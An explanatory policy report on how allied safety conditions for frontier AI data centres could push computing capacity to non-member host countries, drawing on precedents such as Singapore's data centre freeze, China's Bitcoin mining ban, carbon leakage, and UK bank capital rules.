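# Leakage of Frontier AI Compute to Countries Outside an Allied Conditions Coalition

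## What allied host conditions and compute leakage are

Compute leakage is the shift of artificial intelligence (AI) computing capacity from countries that impose conditions on it to countries that do not. The most capable AI models depend on very large data centres full of specialised chips, and a government can set rules for the data centres on its own soil. Several allied governments could form an allied conditions coalition by agreeing to set the same safety and governance rules for theirs. Countries in the coalition are members, and any other country with large AI data centres is a non-member host. A company that found the rules too slow or too intrusive might then build its next data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Malaysia or India, and the rules would cover less computing power than the members intended.

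Public records show no such coalition in force as of early December 2026. Leakage from one is therefore a projection, though the buildings, owners and laws it would involve already exist.

### Frontier data centres and their power

AI data centres are used for training, which makes or improves a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers. "Frontier compute" means the chips and data centres that do this work for the most capable models. One example is Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas that serves OpenAI. It will need about as much electricity as the city of Seattle (roughly one gigawatt, or GW), a plot larger than 450 football pitches, about two years of construction and $32 billion, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

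The buildings contain cabinets a little over two metres tall, each with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. One cabinet draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre, and air alone cannot cool it. The machines also hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which makes the site a target for spies. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists theft of weights, sabotage and covert access among the risks of putting such sites abroad.

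Only a little over 60 very large AI data centers were running or under construction in July 2026, according to an Epoch AI count reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Together they had the computing power of about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 27% of the AI compute then deployed worldwide.

Planners usually measure a site by its electric power, since the supply of power largely decides where a company can build. The conversion from chips to power is simple:

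power = number of chips × power per chip, including each chip's share of servers, networking and cooling

The second term is much larger than the figure on the chip's data sheet. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the GPUs by 1.53 for the other parts of the server, by 1.14 for the equipment that connects servers, and by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The whole facility therefore draws about 2.44 watts at its peak for each watt that goes into a GPU. Hyperscalers, the companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large cloud data centres, cool more efficiently, and Epoch AI uses 1.2 instead of 1.4 in its site estimates for them.

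A cabinet that draws 100 kilowatts for 72 GPUs uses about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including the server. Networking and cooling raise that to between 1.9 and 2.2 kilowatts. According to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), Abilene ran an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts by December 2025, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip. The paper describes the GB200 as the most common choice for the largest projects of 2026. Two kilowatts per chip is therefore a reasonable round number, though probably slightly low, because the power figures for both the cabinet and Abilene are minimums. At that rate, one gigawatt supports about 500,000 GB200 chips. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a facility costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of power, most of it for servers and networks.

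A gigawatt of new chips can provide several times the computing power of a gigawatt of old ones, so comparing capacity lost in one country with capacity gained in another can mislead if both are measured only in gigawatts. To account for chip performance, analysts convert to H100-equivalents by dividing a site's peak 8-bit operations per second by roughly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, the peak for a single H100.

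### Owners, tenants and hosts

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) reports that most companies that develop frontier models do not own the chips they use. They mostly rent them, sometimes through several other companies. An older and partly speculative entry in another Epoch AI database listed the data centre developer Crusoe as involved in building at Abilene, Oracle as leasing the cluster, Microsoft as leasing it from Oracle, and OpenAI as renting it from Microsoft. Such contracts are often secret, so outsiders (and sometimes, presumably, the host government) cannot tell how much of a site each company uses. A rule for data centres has to specify which of these companies must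 comply. The operator knows how heavily the chips are used, but the tenant may be the only one who knows what they are computing.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two legal grounds on which a state can claim authority over a data centre. Under the territorial principle, a host country may regulate what happens on its soil, whoever owns the building. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own companies wherever they operate, so the US government can claim authority over a site that Microsoft runs in another country. Both principles apply to a large share of investment outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the 775 existing and planned projects there, but those projects made up 48% of the investment value, which the paper uses as a rough proxy for computing capacity.

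A legal claim does not by itself give a government control. Richardson and colleagues say that actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Liu and Turobov, who mapped the AI supply chain across 47 countries and territories, likewise hold in *AI supply chain country report* (2026) that neither a company's headquarters nor the place where it operates establishes government control by itself.

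Hosting a data center does give a country leverage over the company that runs it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a host can tax the operator, enforce rules on where data must stay and require work with local partners. They add that a company with capital sunk into the country is easier to inspect and bargain with than one that serves it from another continent. The host has less leverage before construction starts, because the company can still build elsewhere, and much of the argument about leakage concerns campuses that have not yet been built.

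### Three levels of conditions

The conditions that members might adopt range from paperwork to a veto, and can be grouped as light, medium and strict. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described most of this range, but as successive phases of national regulation rather than as options for a coalition.

Light conditions consist of reporting and customer checks. For example, an operator would have to tell the government that it runs a large data centre and report any very large computing job it does for a foreign customer. US companies already had a duty of this kind when Belfield wrote in September 2024.

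Medium conditions add inspections and security standards. An inspector might visit a site to verify that nobody has tampered with the chips and that the equipment matches the operator's usage reports. The security standards could be hard to meet. Belfield cites a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND. At the third step, a site can probably keep out criminal hacking groups and disloyal insiders, and Belfield judged in 2024 that no company had reached it yet. The top steps, which are meant to withstand attacks by states, might require help from the host's intelligence agencies.

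Strict conditions also require a regulator to approve large training runs and give it the power to stop them. A developer planning a run above some threshold (commonly 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in 2024) would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and could not begin until the regulator agreed. The regulator would also need a way to detect unreported runs. One proposal that Belfield describes would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to return a solution in time may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about the content of the work.

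The three levels are proposals, and no group of allied governments appears to have adopted any of them as common conditions for hosting AI data centres. The closest is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its declaration on 12 December 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). The EU signed in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories by August. On data centres, the signatories express a wish to build "trusted information networks", according to the text published by the Lithuanian government. The declaration is non-binding (Ng, *Singapore signs US-led Pax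 Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, 2025), so it could hardly impose hosting conditions. When Bean reviewed the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, it had produced few concrete projects even on supply chains.

Several of the most likely destinations for leakage already belong to Pax Silica, the closest existing group to a conditions coalition, which complicates any attempt to turn it into one. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, according to Gulf News' *Pax Silica*, and India joined on 20 February, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Plugs Into Pax Silica as AI Supply Chains Realign*. If Pax Silica adopted conditions and these countries accepted them, building there would no longer be a way to avoid them. But a group that includes these countries might well agree only to light conditions.

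Individual governments have gone further, mostly on energy and water. Australia is preparing mandatory standards for large data centres and intends to legislate separate AI standards in early 2027. These would include conditions "associated with delivering AI training". In *Nine governments, one rulebook*, the law firm Clayton Utz could not determine what that phrase means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed Canada's framework, but BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada’s new data centre framework* describes it as voluntary and without penalties. The shared commitments that cross borders come from other bodies. For example, Cities Today's *Cities launch global data centre pact as AI demand grows* describes a pact among city governments on planning and resources. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call for a "compute coalition" of democracies with common rules on transparency and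 testing. It was still a proposal in June 2026, and they had in mind a loose network whose first purpose is to build faster.

### The leakage rate

Leakage, defined strictly, is compute that sits in non-member countries because of the conditions and that would otherwise have been in member countries. (The word comes from climate policy, where carbon leakage means emissions that move abroad when one country restricts them.) The usual summary is a ratio:

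leakage rate = capacity gained by non-members because of the conditions ÷ capacity lost by members because of the conditions

Suppose members lose 2 GW and non-members gain 1.2 GW. The leakage rate is 1.2 ÷ 2, or 60%. At two kilowatts per chip, members lose room for about a million chips and non-members gain room for 600,000. Companies cancelled the remaining 0.8 GW or postponed it beyond the period in question. A government that wants AI development to slow down may be content with that reduction, but one that was counting on the tax revenue will not.

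Both the numerator and the denominator of the leakage rate count only changes that happen because of the conditions. In an invented example, Gulf data centres have 1 GW today and would reach 3 GW by 2030 without a coalition, but 4.2 GW with one. The numerator is then 1.2 GW, the difference between the two 2030 figures. Someone who counted all the growth since today would use 3.2 GW and report a leakage rate of 160% instead of 60%. This mistake is a real risk because the Gulf is growing anyway. President Trump announced agreements for frontier data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, and whatever those agreements would have produced without a coalition is part of the baseline. An enlargement of them would count as leakage only if the conditions caused it.

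Members' losses are also measured against what would have happened without the coalition. If their capacity would have grown from 10 GW to 20 GW but instead reaches 18 GW, they have lost 2 GW, even though their capacity nearly doubled. Nobody can observe that alternative, so every leakage rate is an estimate that depends on a forecast.

The leakage rate is useful for judging whether a rule mostly moves compute or mostly prevents it. Judging the size of the gap in the coalition's coverage also requires the size of the loss in gigawatts. A rate of 60% on a loss of 2 GW puts 1.2 GW outside the conditions, while a rate of 20% on a loss of 20 GW puts 4 GW outside them.

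### Four ways for compute to leak

The leakage channel most people picture is construction abroad, in which a company builds its next campus in a non-member country when it would otherwise have chosen a member country. Even in the UAE, the fastest of the ten countries Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled, a major project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation.

Workloads can move between existing sites without any new construction. If the members, including Britain, adopt strict conditions, a developer that rents capacity in both Britain and Malaysia can move a training run to Malaysia and move inference from Malaysia to Britain. Each country's total capacity would stay the same, so a leakage formula that counts buildings would show no leakage, even though the training run that the members wanted to approve would have left Britain. Detecting this shift requires applying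 the formula to training and inference capacity separately, to measure how many gigawatts of training the members lost and the non-members gained.

Chips can leak even when no company relocates. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that chip production had become a binding limit on the growth of AI compute in 2026. When chips are this scarce, other buyers are waiting for any that a member's project does not take. If a British project shrinks, for example, an unconnected buyer in Saudi Arabia can get chips sooner. If the supply of chips stayed fixed and every freed chip went to non-members, the leakage rate through this channel alone would be 100%. In practice, other buyers inside the coalition would take some of the freed chips, which would reduce the members' combined loss, and US export licences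 limit who else can buy.

Non-member governments may also weaken their own rules to attract the investment. Hosts already compete this way without a coalition. Brookings counts permissive siting rules among the Gulf's attractions, and India offers foreign data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday if they serve customers worldwide. A coalition would give such hosts another set of conditions to undercut. The damage can exceed what the leakage rate measures, because a host that drops an inspection rule to win a new campus also drops it for its existing data centres. Looser rules might even attract projects that no member would have hosted, in which case non-members could gain more than members lost.

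The channels overlap, so it is easy to count the same capacity twice. If a company builds 1.2 GW in Saudi Arabia, fills it with chips originally meant for a member country, and chose the site because the government there relaxed a rule, non-members have gained only 1.2 GW in total.

### Whether the United States is a member

All of this depends heavily on the United States. Epoch AI estimated on 27 October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 had ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. The estimate combines customs records with data on domestic production. According to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, customs records can reveal so much because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the late manufacturing step that assembles them into usable parts. The same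 report put the US share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026, and noted that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but relies on weaker ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had earlier used a different method, adding up the performance of known computing clusters, and found about 75% in the United States and 15% in China. Both methods show where the chips are or were sent, but not who uses them.

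If the United States stayed outside, it would be by far the largest alternative host. Moving there would be easy because the big cloud companies are American and need no export licence to install chips at home. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also rank the country second of their ten for the value of a new data centre, just behind the UAE. Nearly all the compute that members lost might go there, but they would not have much to lose. Even a coalition of every country except the United States and China would start with only that 18%, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the EU's share of the world's high-performance AI compute at less than 5% in 2025. If such a coalition lost half a gigawatt and nine-tenths of it moved to Texas, the leakage rate would be 90%, but the amount lost would be smaller than one large campus. A more serious weakness would be that most frontier compute had never been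 under the coalition's conditions.

If the United States joined, the conditions would cover most of the world's AI compute from the first day. Companies avoiding them would have to use hosts that now hold a small share of that compute and mostly depend on American chips. The leakage rate would probably be lower, but each percentage point would represent far more compute, because strict conditions could hold back a great deal of construction in a country that takes more than three-quarters of the new supply.

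If the United States joined the coalition, American companies might also gain less by leaving. Under the nationality principle, the US government could apply the coalition's conditions to American operators abroad, who account for nearly half the value of the foreign projects that Richardson and colleagues catalogued. If Microsoft moved a campus from Virginia to Malaysia, the move would still count as leakage, because leakage is defined by location, but Microsoft might have to file the same reports. It would be harder to apply the conditions to a campus operated by a Malaysian or Emirati company.

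## What happened when earlier hosts tightened their rules

No coalition is in force, so evidence on leakage has to come from governments that tightened other rules. Singapore and Ireland restricted data centres because of the electricity they use. China banned Bitcoin mining, which, like AI, relies on chips and electricity. Economists have also measured leakage from carbon prices and bank regulation, with better data than anyone has for data centres. How well each case applies to AI depends on whether the equipment can move, how many suppliers sell it, whether a good substitute site is nearby, and whether the rule forbids the activity or only makes it more expensive.

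### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, which capped the city's capacity at 1.4 GW, according to The Edge Singapore. The government lifted the freeze in 2022 but still chose among applicants. Its pilot round that July required a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or lower (Publicnow, 2023), meaning a facility could use at most 0.3 watts on cooling and other overheads for each watt that reached its computers. The quota after the freeze was 60 MW a year, according to EdgeProp. A second round opened on 1 December 2025 and offered at least 200 MW, according to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application*.

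Many developers went next door. The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* (2024) describes a rapid migration to Batam in Indonesia and above all to Johor, the Malaysian state just across a narrow strait. By February 2024 Johor had more than 1,500 MW at all stages, from early plans to working sites, and most of the growth had come in the previous three years, according to the market research firm DC Byte (2024). (The firm's profile of the state, DC Byte's *Johor*, lists 6,521 MW.)

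These totals are a poor guide to the leakage rate. Singapore added roughly 150 MW a year between 2015 and 2020, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*, so a three-year pause meant forgoing about 450 MW. Dividing Johor's 1,500 MW by that gives a rate above 300%, which is surely far too high. Much of the 1,500 MW was planned but not built. In one six-month period, according to BeBeez, Johor gained 90 MW of working capacity, 118 MW of new construction and 1.6 GW of committed or early-stage projects, so about 5% of the additions were running. The total also includes whatever Johor would have attracted without the pause. If 300 MW had been built because of the pause, the rate would be 67%, but no published study appears to give the true rate.

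Johor had other attractions, including land, power, lower costs and Malaysian agencies that courted foreign operators. The timing also makes it harder to attribute the boom to Singapore's freeze. EdgeProp dates the start of Malaysia's boom to the end of 2022, after Singapore had lifted the freeze and just as ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush for computing capacity. Singapore's restrictions could still have contributed, because data centres take years to plan and build, and the quota kept Singapore nearly closed even after the freeze ended. Separating the effect of those restrictions from that of the worldwide rush would require a comparison with similar Malaysian sites far from Singapore.

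The clearest evidence, though it is a forecast, concerns developers who had shown they preferred Singapore by applying to build there first. Their second-round proposals came to far more than the 200 MW that the government provisionally awarded, and the credit-rating agency Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to shift to Johor, according to Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

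Singapore's experience closely resembles the AI case, because existing data centres stayed where they were and only new projects went elsewhere. But two features probably made leakage higher than a coalition should expect. First, Johor is an unusually good substitute because it is close by and, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024) notes, tied to Singapore by regional economic partnerships. Second, Singapore used a quota, which, unlike an inspection rule, turns away even companies that would gladly meet every condition.

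### Dublin's grid limits

Ireland got a similar result without announcing a freeze. In November 2021 the energy regulator declined to impose a moratorium, as The Journal reported, and told the grid operators to judge each data centre's application against set criteria. The operators could offer a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The law firm William Fry calls the effect a de facto moratorium. In the Irish Examiner's *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables*, an industry body also describes a four-year de facto moratorium.

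The regulator issued a new policy on 12 December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026), the criteria for data centres above 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW) include new generation on site or nearby that the operator can switch on when needed, and new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of annual demand. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reported that the data centres must also supply power to the wider market.

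Around Dublin, this requirement works as a ban, even for companies rich enough to pay for it. Every conventional generator adds to the current that flows during a short circuit, and those currents already threaten to exceed what Dublin's circuit breakers can interrupt. EirGrid, the national grid operator, therefore treats the greater Dublin region as fully constrained in its *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026). It sees room for 150 to 300 MW near Galway, Limerick and Cork, but probably not before the mid-2030s. An AI coalition could produce the same effect by accident if it required a level of security that no commercial site had reached, because companies could not comply however much they were willing to spend.

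No public figures appear to trace where the projects that Dublin turned away went, so a leakage rate can't be calculated from this case. Ireland has contracts for 2 GW of data centres, and after four years of near-closure EirGrid still found interest in a further 6 GW. This suggests that some developers may have postponed Irish projects instead of moving them, which would lower the leakage rate. But expressions of interest cost almost nothing, and the same company may have made them in several countries at once.

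### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

The records for Bitcoin are far better. Miners run machines that guess at a mathematical puzzle, and whoever solves it first earns newly created coins. The number of guesses per second, or hashrate, measures the network's total computing power. One exahash per second (EH/s), the unit used here, is a billion billion guesses per second.

China announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining in May 2021, and by July no mining was reported there. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of mining from location data supplied by mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their machines. The table's 2021 and 2022 figures come from three of its releases: *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*, *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) and *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The last column uses industry figures from *Global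 Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026).

| Share of global hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The global hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021. Rauchs reported that it rebounded by 20% over July and August, and by late December it had almost fully recovered. It set a new record in February 2022.

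Part of the change in shares is arithmetic. If China's 46% had vanished and no machine had moved, the American share would still have risen from 16.8% to about 31%. The figures therefore do not show that all the lost computing moved abroad within six months.

American mining was also growing before the ban. It rose from 15.7 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.2 in June, and reached 71.0 by January 2022. If it had kept adding the same amount each month, it would have reached about 41, which leaves 30 EH/s unexplained by the earlier trend. The unexplained amount falls to 18 if we assume the same percentage growth instead, which would have brought it to about 53. China's share had been falling since September 2019, when it was 75.5%.

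Some of the computing never left China. Reported Chinese hashrate jumped from zero in August 2021 to 30.5 EH/s in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubted that anyone could build so much hidden capacity in a month. More likely, many miners had kept running and disguised their location with virtual private networks. Ireland and Germany together showed about 9% of world hashrate in August, with little or no sign of actual mining in either country. By January 2022 China's 21.1% share came to roughly 40 EH/s, more than the United States had gained beyond its earlier trend on either assumption. Mining in China has continued despite the ban. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share at 14.1% in late 2025, and Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) describes miners using cheap electricity in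 Xinjiang.

Electricity records avoid the problem of disguised locations. George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, compared the four Chinese provinces that held nearly 90% of the country's mining with other provinces, before and after the ban. They used the other provinces to estimate what would have happened without the ban, a method called difference-in-differences. Monthly electricity consumption in each mining province fell by 1,170 gigawatt-hours, or about 5%. The same comparison between American states with and without large mining operations showed that consumption rose in the mining states. The relocation offset 31% to 37% of the ban's effect.

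That is the closest available figure to a leakage rate for computing, and it is probably too low for mining as a whole because it counts only the United States as a destination. Kazakhstan also took in a good deal of mining. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of machines crossing the border from China. The country soon ran short of electricity. Fortune (2021) reported a government estimate that unregistered farms might be using twice as much electricity as registered ones, and President Tokayev complained that the state saw practically no financial return. Outages, higher taxes and a crackdown followed, and by 2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of the ten largest mining countries. A country that welcomes displaced computing may later lack the electricity or the willingness to keep it.

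Mining was especially likely to leak for two reasons, both given in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024). The equipment is highly mobile, and some of it already sits in containers. The network also pays out the same number of new coins however many machines compete for them, so each machine that stops in China raises the expected income of all the others. AI has no such fixed payout, but a weaker version of the effect might occur if the loss of capacity in member countries let data centres elsewhere charge higher rent.

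AI hardware is harder to move than a mining rig because it depends on liquid cooling, fast networks and a building designed around both. George and colleagues accept that AI data centres may be less mobile, but point out that cloud companies can send the work to another facility without moving hardware. A frontier AI campus is also harder to hide. Underground miners survived in small, scattered sites with off-grid power, and nobody could run a frontier campus that way. Covert AI work is more likely to be a training run that a legal data centre fails to report.

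The same paper also covers a change unrelated to location. In September 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, switched to a method that needs almost no computing. Its miners had used general-purpose GPUs, and they moved many of them to other coins, which reduced the electricity savings by about 30%. AI chips are more like those GPUs than like Bitcoin machines, which can do only one job, so if a coalition restricted training but not inference, some of the chips would probably stay in the country and be used for inference.

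### Carbon prices

Leakage has been studied most in carbon pricing, where models and observations have produced different results. Under an emissions trading system, regulated firms need a permit for each tonne they emit, while competitors abroad may pay nothing. The fear that dirty production will move to places with lax rules is called the pollution haven hypothesis.

Economic models mostly predict moderate carbon leakage. One analysis pooled 310 estimates from 25 studies and found average leakage of 14% without countermeasures and 6% with a border adjustment, which also charges importers for the carbon in their goods. A later paper, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), found an average of 27% across 25 modelling studies, with a range from −8% to 90%. Rates can be negative because cleaner technology can spread abroad and cut emissions there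 too. The choice of models may explain part of the gap between the two averages. In the later paper's sample, models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower models, which often cover only energy or a single heavy industry.

Studies of firms' actual behavior find much less leakage through international trade. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three studies and got an effect of 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.09, which is consistent with no effect. They also found no significant shift of emissions between the regulated and unregulated branches of the same company. But these results come largely from the early years of the European carbon-pricing system, when regulators gave vulnerable industries so many free permits that firms hardly paid the carbon price and had little reason to move production elsewhere.

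For investment, by contrast, the pooled effect across 25 estimates from four studies was 1.07, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.59. (These are effect sizes, so they cannot be compared with the models' 27%.) The shift was stronger in industries that trade heavily, can relocate easily or need less capital. In China's pilot schemes, it appeared within about three years, at an average price of only $5 a tonne. However, one study in the review found that total leakage stayed small.

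For AI, the investment result matters more than the trade result. An existing steelworks usually keeps running under a carbon price, and an existing data centre would probably do the same under new conditions. The risk is that companies will build the next one elsewhere. Data centres are as expensive as heavy industrial plants, which should limit leakage, but their output travels by cable, so they don't have the freight costs that keep a cement works near its customers.

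In the models, leakage also depends heavily on membership. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, each extra ten percentage points of world emissions under the scheme lowered the predicted leakage rate by almost five points. They cite one model in which leakage through industrial competition fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the European Union's effort. The carbon price had almost no effect on the predicted rate.

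### Capital rules for British banks

In the banking case, activity could avoid the tighter rules without leaving the country. Between 1998 and 2007, the UK regulator set a separate minimum for each bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, ranging from 8% to 23% of its risk-weighted assets. These minimums applied to British banks and the UK subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' UK branches, because those answered to their home regulators, who typically required 8%.

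Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used this split to measure how much lending moved. For each of 173 foreign branches, they calculated how much the capital rules had tightened for regulated banks that lent to the same industries. This let them separate lending cuts caused by the rules from those caused by weak demand, and see how the branch responded. When the rules reduced regulated banks' lending growth by 1%, the branches raised theirs by about 3%.

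The branches were much smaller, so this does not mean that they replaced three times what was lost. The average branch lent £0.63 billion a quarter and the average regulated bank £9.5 billion, and there were 173 branches to 104 regulated banks:

leakage = 3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 33%

The true figure is probably higher, since borrowers could also turn to lenders abroad or sell bonds. Aiyar and colleagues also mention preliminary evidence that groups owning both a regulated subsidiary and an unregulated branch moved loans from one balance sheet to the other, and that this effect was larger than between unrelated lenders. A cloud company with data centres in both Britain and Malaysia would be in a similar position.

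The comparison is limited because loans are easier to move than any machine. But the rule only raised costs and left every bank free to lend, and competitors in the same market still replaced a third of the lost lending. Most small borrowers could not easily have gone abroad, because lenders rely on local knowledge of them, but they did not need to when those competitors could lend to them at home.

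### Features that predict high leakage

| Case | Type of rule | What moved | Nearest substitute | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Freeze, then a quota | New projects | Johor, across the strait | None published |
| Dublin | Criteria that few could meet | Unknown | Unclear | None published |
| Bitcoin in China | Ban | Machines | United States, Kazakhstan | 31–37%, counting the US only |
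| Carbon prices | Cost | Mostly new investment | Varies by industry | Models average 14–27% |
| UK bank capital | Cost | Loans | Foreign branches in the UK | About 33% |

The best predictor of leakage seems to be whether a close substitute is ready for use. This explains why a rule that only raised costs shifted a third of the lost bank lending elsewhere, while carbon prices barely changed trade in heavy goods. The substitute also needs room to grow, which Kazakhstan lacked.

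Whether existing equipment can move matters less than one might expect. Portable equipment made the Bitcoin exodus fast, but Singapore lost projects to Johor even though no servers moved. Most of the AI capacity at stake has yet to be built, so it too could go elsewhere without any equipment being moved.

Rules that prohibit an activity probably cause more leakage than rules that make it more expensive, because a company can't get around a ban by spending more to comply. The evidence here is thinner, since nobody has measured the effects of both kinds of rule in the same industry. If the pattern holds, reporting duties and customer checks should cause little leakage, and a power to stop training runs should cause the most. Inspections and security standards could act as either added expenses or bans, depending on whether companies can meet them at all.

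The two best studies agree on one-third, but that does not establish a general rule, because they measured different things and both left out some of the places where the activity could have gone. Neither tested the effect of controlling the supply of equipment, which is the feature that most sets AI apart. China's exports of mining machines to the United States rose after its ban, and foreign branches in London were free to raise money to lend. Many AI chips, by contrast, need an American licence to be exported. If the United States were a member, the coalition could withhold the hardware that a substitute site needs, and none of the earlier hosts used a power like that. If the United States were not a member, the precedents would apply with little adjustment.

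## When conditions would change where a company builds

Whether another site is a close enough substitute to cause leakage is partly a question of money. A company choosing where to build compares what each site would earn over its life with what it would cost. Conditions change the choice only when:

cost of the conditions the company would escape > extra cost of the next-best available site

The left side excludes conditions that follow a company abroad, as American rules could follow American operators. The right side includes only sites where the company can get power, chips and any export licence it needs in time, so a cheap plot with a ten-year wait for electricity does not count.

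### What a company weighs

The Carnegie Endowment's model is the best public attempt to price these choices. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a hypothetical new 100 MW data centre full of GB200 chips in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country they add up construction, equipment, running costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, then add eight times average yearly earnings as the site's value after that. They discount future money at 6% a year above inflation, roughly what capital costs a big technology company. The total, which they call life cycle value, is about $10 billion for the American site. The table shows how much of that value various setbacks would remove.

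| Change at a 100 MW site in the United States | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening 12 months late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opening 6 months late | $353 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening 3 months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
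| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Expected revenue comes first in any siting decision. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the site's value, or some $850 million, because most costs stay the same. An 18-month delay would reduce the value by slightly more than that.

The date of first operation comes next. A one-year delay costs $543 million in the model, and most of that seems to be discounting. At a 6% discount rate, $10 billion of value that arrives a year late is worth 10 ÷ 1.06, or $9.43 billion, a similar loss of $570 million. In effect, the model treats a late data centre as the same data centre a year later, which probably understates the harm to an AI developer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a developer with earlier access to chips can train better models, win more customers and use those models to build the next ones. The model values computing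 at its rental price, even when the owner uses it, so it leaves out any advantage beyond that price.

Power prices matter less than public debate suggests, because electricity costs less than 5% of revenue in the model's American baseline. Construction costs matter even less. Chips and other computing equipment account for 70% to 80% of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so India's cheap labour does not make up for slower construction there.

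A large enough tax concession can matter a great deal. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that India's tax holiday could save an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as the site would gain by opening a year earlier. They left the tax holiday out of their main results because India had not yet put it into effect.

The model assumes a hyperscaler that pays from its own cash. A company that borrows is more exposed to delay, because it often has to secure the money in advance and pay interest while it waits. Its cost of capital may also be higher. At 10% instead of 6%, a one-year delay would reduce the project's value by about 9%.

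Security is the hardest item to price, and the model includes no estimate for the theft of model weights. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that a company choosing a data centre in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur purely on price could lose far more in stolen intellectual property than it saves. A company can estimate this cost roughly. If it values its secrets at $20 billion and thinks a foreign site raises the chance of theft by five percentage points, it should add $1 billion to the cost of that site.

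Host rules, the last item on the list, can affect nearly all the others. A rule may raise running costs, delay the opening, worry lenders or, if it improves security, make theft less likely.

### How far to trust the country ranking

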